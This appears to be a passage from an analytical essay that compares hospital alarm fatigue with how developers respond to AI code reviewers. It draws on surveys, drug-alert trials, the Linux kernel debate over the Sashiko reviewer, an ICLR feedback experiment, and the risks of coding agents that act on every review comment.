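| Comments were too verbose or complex | 53% |
| The author did not engage with AI comments | 45% |
| A comment was not worth leaving, such as a nitpick | 42% |
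| There were too many comments | 39% |
| A comment was inaccurate or incomplete | 35% |
| AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify | 28% |
| The author did not engage with comments that seemed to need a response | 23% |

Respondents complained more often about long, trivial or numerous comments than about wrong ones. In hospital terms, they objected mainly to nonactionable alarms in general, not specifically to false ones. The 35 percent is also not an error rate. If an AI reviewer posts 10 comments on every pull request and one is always wrong, a developer will see a wrong comment on every pull request, even though 90 percent are correct.

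The most common complaint was about missed issues, which these respondents could notice because they were reviewing the same code themselves.

Newman and colleagues also asked what people did with AI comments on pull requests they reviewed. Of 1,202 respondents, 89 percent said they checked whether comments were valid or relevant, 56 percent dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and 51 percent endorsed or added to useful ones. Only 4 percent said they mostly ignored the comments. People could choose several answers. The 89 percent is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how many comments get checked.

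One interviewee, a software architect who spent more than 20 hours a week reviewing code, gave an explanation very close to the cry-wolf effect. The architect said the first versions of the company's review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". However, this is one person's view of how other people behave.

An engineering manager had noticed that when people see an AI review, they conclude that no human has reviewed the change. They might then give even accurate comments little weight. Another interviewee worried instead that people were changing their code to follow AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense, which introduced new problems.

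Complaints can also change how a tool is used before people give up on it. One developer's review agent posted comments automatically until colleagues complained that it was far too verbose. He now runs it privately and sifts the comments himself. In the survey, 11 percent of respondents reported scaling back AI review because of negative feedback.

### Why only 4 percent say they mostly ignore AI comments

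The 4 percent figure is hard to reconcile with data from public repositories, where about 85 percent of the conversations that AI reviewers start get no reply. One reason for the gap is that the survey asked reviewers, while the author of a pull request is usually the person expected to fix the code or answer. A reviewer can read an AI comment, agree with it and leave the rest to the author. In the table, 45 percent of the same respondents said that authors often failed to engage with AI comments, but only 23 percent said this happened as often with comments they thought needed a response. Reviewers therefore seem to have found much of the silence acceptable.

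A developer can fix a problem or reject a comment without replying, so she can truthfully say she checks AI comments even if she leaves most of them unanswered.

The company may also be unusual. Its developers have wide access to AI tools, and 48 percent of respondents said the strategies in use included encouraging colleagues to engage with AI comments. Volunteers on public projects may have no colleagues to encourage them. The low response rate adds further doubt. Developers who had lost interest in AI review may have ignored the survey, but those with strong complaints may have been especially keen to answer it, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

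Finally, people probably under-report neglect. "Mostly ignored them" is an unflattering answer even in an anonymous survey, and somebody who skips only a third of all comments has no reason to choose it. *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, another interview study, warns that faulty memory and the wish to make a good impression may affect what nurses say. Nurses also can't report alarms they never noticed, and developers who scroll past comments out of habit may not remember them.

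Researchers can't tell from Newman and colleagues' data how much each of these reasons contributes. They could find out more by asking code authors about particular threads from the previous week and comparing their answers with the record. An answer such as "I fixed it" or "I never saw it" would explain why a thread got no reply when the repository doesn't show the reason.

### What people believe about the cause

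These accounts are most useful for the reasons people give. Two nurses may silence the same alarm, one because she assumes it is false and the other because she is busy with another patient. A recording would show the same action, but the first nurse needs a more accurate monitor and the second needs more staff. Interviews can also reveal causes that nobody had thought to measure, such as the belief that an AI review means no human has looked.

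A person's explanation doesn't prove the cause, and nurses disagree about which cause matters most. Nurses in the West Bank survey ranked nine barriers to managing alarms, placing too few staff just ahead of frequent false alarms. When Lewandowska and colleagues averaged the four earlier surveys in their 2020 review, false alarms came first, but they were the top answer in only two of the four. Nurses in another survey ranked staffing first, and those in the fourth chose the difficulty of telling where an alarm was coming from.

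One barrier that the questionnaire asked nurses to rank was false alarms "which lead to reduced attention or response". Anyone who ranked it highly was also accepting a causal claim that the questionnaire's designers had written. In the larger of the two filming studies in Philadelphia, a patient's recent nonactionable alarms were not measurably linked to how fast nurses responded. Nurses may be right about the effect of years of false alarms, or they may blame the alarms because they find them more irritating than a heavy workload.

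Developers' beliefs about AI review are just as hard to test against their other answers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78 percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Yet people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than people who had not. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI, which would explain the difference even if AI did not make it harder to keep up.

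Researchers could test the architect's explanation at the same company by comparing developers who used the noisy early bot with equally experienced developers who joined after it had improved. If the early noise is why people ignore the bot now, those who joined later should act on more of its correct comments.

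## Voluntary and compulsory responses

A nurse has to answer alarms, while a developer can usually skip an AI reviewer's comment or stop using the tool. The comparison between them is weakest here, because loss of interest takes a different form in each setting. People who must respond can do so without paying attention, for example by clicking a warning away unread, but people with a choice can drop the tool, which leaves no ignored warnings to count. Hospital software that checks drug orders comes in both optional and compulsory forms, so it gives a better idea of the effect of compulsion than bedside monitors do.

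### Who can opt out

Even if a nurse silences alarms or widens their limits, the patient stays connected to the monitor, so neglect remains visible. A log might show that an alarm sounded at 3:10 and nobody came until 3:20. But a software team that deletes its AI reviewer has no later record to examine.

Some hospital staff can opt out of alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on sensors that patients wear, reports that some wards deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had shown that they would exhaust the nurses. Staff can also stop relying on alerts without switching them off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said the electronic record gave no effective alerts, so "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved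 there". A survey of alert fatigue would count this person as unaffected, although they would probably ignore any useful alert.

Developers can't always choose whether to use an AI reviewer. That decision often belongs to whoever administers the project or the company's account, and a developer whose employer insists on AI review is in a position closer to the nurse's. In July 2026, GitHub released a product called Code Quality that, once enabled, requested a review from its AI reviewer, Copilot, on every pull request, including unfinished drafts, and again each time the author pushed new code. GitHub (2026) reversed this less than three weeks later, explaining that users had said adding a reviewer should be their choice. Those users may have objected to the cost of Copilot reviews rather than to noise.

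### Drug alerts that doctors can override

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. Most of these warnings are soft stops, which the doctor can override. A hard stop blocks the order until some condition is met, such as cancelling the other drug.

Doctors override most soft stops. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier review that put the share between 49 and 96 percent. In their own data, 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies between 2010 and 2013 and accepted fewer than 1 percent. The clinicians accepted about a fifth of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

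An override is better evidence than an unanswered code comment, because the alert was on the clinician's screen and the clinician acted on it. But it doesn't show that the clinician read the alert or that overriding it was a mistake. A doctor may override a drug-interaction alert knowing that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and reminders, too many to check which overrides were appropriate.

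Repetition explains part of the high override rate. Almost a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within the same year. Clinicians overrode 99.9 percent of the repeats when they had overridden the first alert, and 58.4 percent when they had accepted it. The 99.9 percent figure could reflect either reflex or consistency. A doctor who decided in March that a combination was safe for a patient has little reason to decide otherwise in June, but each renewal adds another override to the count. An AI reviewer that re-examines the whole change after every edit could accumulate rejections in the same way.

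Ancker and colleagues compared overload with desensitisation and found that clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders lowered acceptance by another 10 percent. Neither the number of patients a clinician saw nor the number of visits affected acceptance.

Much of the 30 percent drop in the acceptance rate could occur even if clinicians acted on the same number of reminders per visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she accepted 20 percent of them, she would act on 0.64 per visit. If she received one more and still acted on 0.64, her acceptance rate would fall to 15 percent, close to the 14 percent that a 30 percent drop would produce. So clinicians who received more reminders seem to have acted on nearly as many per visit as the others,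 which suggests a limit on how much they could fit into a visit more than a loss of interest in reminders.

There was little sign of desensitisation. The researchers could follow six new reminders for at least six months, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them. That reminder was for flu vaccination, possibly because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of messages a year, so they could have become desensitised before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

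### A drug alert that was hard to override

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a compulsory response in a randomised trial. Their alert was meant to stop doctors from ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The alert was nearly a hard stop, so doctors could not simply click past it. It changed what they prescribed, but the researchers ended the trial early because the alert was delaying treatment. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, the delays were clinically important for four patients who needed treatment immediately.

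A count of orders would have recorded those four cases as successes, since the alert stopped each doctor from combining the drugs. The alert was also accurate, because the two drugs do interact, but blocking the combination was wrong for those patients. A doctor who knows better can override a soft stop in a few seconds, whereas the patient may lose hours of treatment because of a hard stop, so the same rate of unsuitable warnings does far more harm with hard stops.

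Four delays do not prove that the alert did more harm than good, because it may also have prevented bleeding in other patients. Almost all the studies in the review reported that alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' outcomes reported a benefit. In another exception besides the warfarin trial, more patients had surgical wound infections after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. If the alert caused the rise, it did so because doctors followed it.

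Hospitals can also choose an option between voluntary and compulsory responses. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in which a doctor must enter a password to override an alert. This leaves the decision with the doctor but makes it harder to dismiss an alert by accident. A doctor who enters the password many times a week could still do so without reading the alert.

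### Merge gates

Software projects can use a merge gate to make a response to feedback compulsory. Gates differ in what they require, so some are easier than others for an author to pass without thinking about the feedback.

| Gate | What allows the merge | A way to satisfy it without considering the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Required check | An automated test or scan passes | Weaken the test |
| Required approval | Enough authorised reviewers approve | Ask a colleague who approves quickly |
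| Resolved threads | Somebody marks every comment thread as resolved | Click "Resolve conversation" on each one |
| Maintainer's demand | The author fixes or refutes every point | Make every suggested change, right or wrong |

A required check is the closest equivalent to a hard stop on a drug order because it depends on the code itself. If a test fails because a function crashes on an empty list, the simplest way to merge is usually to fix the function. The rule about threads only requires the author to click to resolve each one, and a noisier AI reviewer creates more of them. An author has little reason to skip two comments on a pull request, but when there are 30, mostly trivial, the rule gives the author a reason to clear them as fast as possible.

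Approvals used to require a person, but this is changing. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes how every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment alone does not affect merging, but since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. The setting is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and Copilot's approval lapses if the author pushes new code.

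In a project that requires one approval, an approval from Copilot could be enough for a change to merge without a second person having read it. A false alarm could then hold up an approval the author needs, so the author would have a reason to deal with it, if only by editing sound code. Missed faults would matter more, because the project could wrongly rely on Copilot's review and merge a faulty change that nobody but its author had read.

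### Do developers resolve threads without reading them?

Nobody seems to have published a count of threads that developers resolved unread, and the gap between resolution and adoption rates can't supply one.

GitHub now lets people give a reason for resolving a Copilot comment, which could help researchers. An author who wants to clear a list of threads can choose "Addressed" for all of them as quickly as any other reason, but researchers can check "Addressed" against the code, unlike "Won't fix". If an author marked 40 comments as addressed and changed nothing related to 15 of them, at least those 15 responses would be suspect, though the author might have pressed the wrong button for some of them by mistake.

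A stronger test would follow projects before and after they began to require resolved threads. Suppose a project's AI reviewer posts 100 comments a month. Before the rule, people resolve 50 threads and change the code after 25 comments. After it, they resolve all 100 and change the code after 27. The rule has produced 50 more resolved threads and two more changes. Authors could be resolving most of the extra threads without reading the comments, or they could be reading more comments and rejecting nearly all the additional ones. The time at which they resolved each thread would help distinguish these explanations. If authors closed a dozen long threads within a few seconds just before merging, they can't have read them then, although they may have read them earlier.

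### The argument over AI review in the Linux kernel

In 2026, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued about whether people who submit code should have to answer an AI reviewer. Developers email their proposed changes, called patches, and a maintainer decides whether to accept them. The process has no software gate, so a maintainer can make a response compulsory by refusing patches without one.

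The AI reviewer was Sashiko, developed by Roman Gushchin. Andrew Morton collects patches for the kernel's memory-management code, part of which Lorenzo Stoakes maintains. In March 2026, in the discussion of Stoakes's patch series *mm/huge_memory* (2026), Morton wrote that he would not apply any patches "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted". Stoakes, who had just worked a 13-hour day revising patches, asked him not to impose this rule. He objected that patch authors would have to answer everything the tool had invented or misunderstood, and that people could not keep answering such comments for as long as the tool could produce them.

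Morton defended the rule with a count of his own emails that mentioned Sashiko. In 22 cases the patch author had replied that the patch needed changes, and in two that it needed none. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Stoakes answered that this made the hit rate about 63 percent at best (22 of 35), and that a review counted as a hit if it had at least one correct comment. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

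The two measures can differ widely. If each review contained two comments, and each comment had a 39 percent chance of being valid, about 63 percent of reviews would contain at least one valid comment (1 − 0.61²). An author who must answer every comment has to deal with the invalid ones too, so precision per comment better reflects the burden. Morton's count may also overstate accuracy, because he decided whether to accept the patches and some authors may have found it easier to make a change than to argue.

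*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) identifies another drawback of compulsory responses. Its author, who works on Linux at Microsoft, sorted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches by searching for characteristic phrases. About 9 percent of the findings concerned bugs that were already in the code. These findings were concentrated in 19 percent of the reviews, where they made up an average of 28 percent of the text. Such a comment is a useful bug report if the patch's author is free to ignore it, but a requirement to resolve it before merging makes them fix a bug that somebody else introduced. The analysis did not check whether the findings were correct. It found almost no duplicates across different patches, so the kind of repetition that Ancker and colleagues measured is unlikely to explain the maintainers' frustration.

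Pedro Falcato, another developer, said that the memory-management team did not require a review from its own human experts before merging, and he thought Sashiko should stay optional unless it was better than those experts. Gushchin did not want authors to have to answer every comment either, partly because a language model can produce different comments each time it examines the same patch. He thought it was reasonable to require answers to comments that the tool rated as critical or high in severity. Authors would then have fewer comments to answer, but the rule relies on the tool's own ratings, so they would still have to answer a false report of a bug if the tool rated it as serious. Stoakes wanted maintainers to consider the serious findings only when they could easily confirm them.

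Most of the rules that followed were voluntary. In April, Park (2026) proposed a guideline for DAMON, a part of the kernel that monitors memory use. It encourages authors to check AI reviews but does not require it. In May, the maintainers of KVM, which runs virtual machines, told contributors that they need not reply to Sashiko unless the maintainer of a particular area said otherwise, though they would probably still have to fix any real flaw it found. Bonzini (2026) added that a short note saying they had read the review would be a courtesy to human reviewers. Contributors did have to disclose any change they made because of Sashiko, which would give researchers a record of responses that most projects lack.

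In late May, Morton (2026) still praised the tool but was "not aware of any team having made it mandatory". In July, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a dispute over Sashiko in which Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called AI a useful tool. He also wrote that the project was not forcing anyone to use it.

A voluntary rule lets people give up on the tool. Fuad Tabba, a Google engineer who writes some of the guidance that Sashiko uses, warned of this in *Citation Needed* (2026), a proposal for a conference session. False reports about difficult code can be so plausible that a maintainer has to spend time disproving them, and Tabba expected that enough of them "will get the tool ignored". This is an informed prediction of a cry-wolf effect, but Tabba gives no figures on how maintainers' responses have changed. The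 same reports would have drawn replies under Morton's original rule, and a high response rate would have hidden the maintainers' loss of confidence.

### Feedback that nobody asked for

People may also ignore feedback because they never wanted it, even if it is good and the tool is new to them. The best evidence comes from outside software. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, asks researchers to review submitted papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference to receive AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the AI posted suggestions for making vague criticisms more specific, correcting misunderstandings or rewording unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference chairs could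 see the suggestions, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

The feedback made reviewers more likely to update their reviews. They updated 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. The comparison slightly favours the feedback because it excludes 3,521 selected reviews on which the system posted nothing, mostly because they were already good. But even if nobody had updated any of those, the rate for all selected reviews would have been 22.4 percent. The changes also seem to have improved the reviews. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 came from reviews where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions.

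Still, almost three quarters of the reviews that received feedback stayed essentially the same. Reviewers incorporated about 18 percent of the system's 69,836 suggestions, close to the share of suggested code edits that developers adopt from AI reviewers. Fatigue with the tool is unlikely to be the reason, because the tool was new, the trial lasted only four weeks, and the designers had added a step to remove trivial suggestions. A low response rate can therefore arise without a long history of false alarms.

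In the trial, the overall rate was low mainly because most reviewers did not act at all, and less because they picked out a few good suggestions from many bad ones. Reviewers who updated their reviews had received 18,322 suggestions, about a quarter of the total, and incorporated two thirds of them. The other suggestions went to reviewers who changed nothing of substance. Some of them may have read the suggestions and disagreed, or had no time left before the deadline. Reviewers who had submitted early were more likely to make changes.

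Reviewers who updated their reviews tended to use a larger share of the suggestions when they had received fewer. Overload could explain this, but Thakkar and colleagues did not randomise the number of suggestions. A review that drew 10 suggestions was probably worse than one that drew two, and its author may have been less willing to do more work on it.

The ICLR trial had no group that requested feedback, so it can't show how much difference asking makes. Sun and colleagues found that developers in public repositories addressed more of one AI reviewer's comments when somebody had requested the review. But people who request a review probably have time to read it and are unsure about their change. To separate these effects, researchers could ask every author whether they wanted an AI review, then post one on a random half of the pull requests regardless of the answer. If the comments were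 equally good but authors who had said no acted on fewer of them, the difference would reflect how much they wanted the review rather than its accuracy. A second experiment could randomise whether authors have to respond to the review, which the ICLR trial also didn't do.

### Coding agents that must answer every comment

A developer can instruct a coding agent to deal with every comment an AI reviewer posts. This makes a response compulsory without adding much work for anyone, at least at first. The agent is not subject to fatigue. GitHub made this arrangement easier to set up in August 2026. When a project requests reviews automatically, pull requests by Copilot's own coding agent now get a full Copilot review instead of a limited one.

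The danger is that the agent will carry out wrong suggestions, as people sometimes do. Stoakes worried that a newcomer to the kernel would keep revising a patch to fix nonexistent problems reported by Sashiko until a human reviewer told them to stop. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a reader posting as iabervon (2026) argued that a tool that finds half of all bugs could still make the code worse if developers act on its convincing false comments. People usually assume, iabervon wrote, that a false comment only wastes time because the developer will leave the code alone. Another reader replied that Sashiko was rarely wrong when it reported a bug with high confidence.

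The harm from an agent that acts on every comment depends on the reviewer's precision and on how often a needless edit breaks something. Suppose that one in four needless edits adds a new fault. If the reviewer posts 100 comments with a precision of 0.6, the agent fixes 60 faults and introduces 10. With a precision of 0.16, it fixes 16 and introduces 21, so the code ends up with five more faults than it had before the review. The break-even precision in this example is 0.2. A team that measured only the response rate would see 100 percent in both cases.

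The agent may also take a long time to finish. Each edit can prompt a new review, and each review can contain new false comments, as Gushchin and Stoakes both recognised. If half of all reviews of correct code raise at least one false comment, the agent will need two reviews on average to get one without comments. If nine in ten do, it will need an average of ten. Each round of needless edits is also another chance to introduce a fault.

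Allowing the agent to reject comments would avoid some of this, provided that it can tell which ones are wrong. If the agent and the reviewer run on similar models, they may misunderstand the code in the same way, and the agent will then agree with false comments. A person could check the agent's decisions, but would then face the original problem of reading a list of disputes without knowing whether any of them matters.

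There is little direct evidence of how often agents obey wrong comments. At OpenAI, more than half of the AI comments on Codex's pull requests led to no code change, so at least one company's agents, or the people supervising them, do not act on every comment. Researchers could measure obedience by giving an agent comments that experts had already judged, half of them wrong, and telling it to answer all of them in one condition and to use its own judgement in the other. Comparing how many wrong comments it acted on, and how many tests failed afterwards, would show how much harm the instruction to answer everything does.
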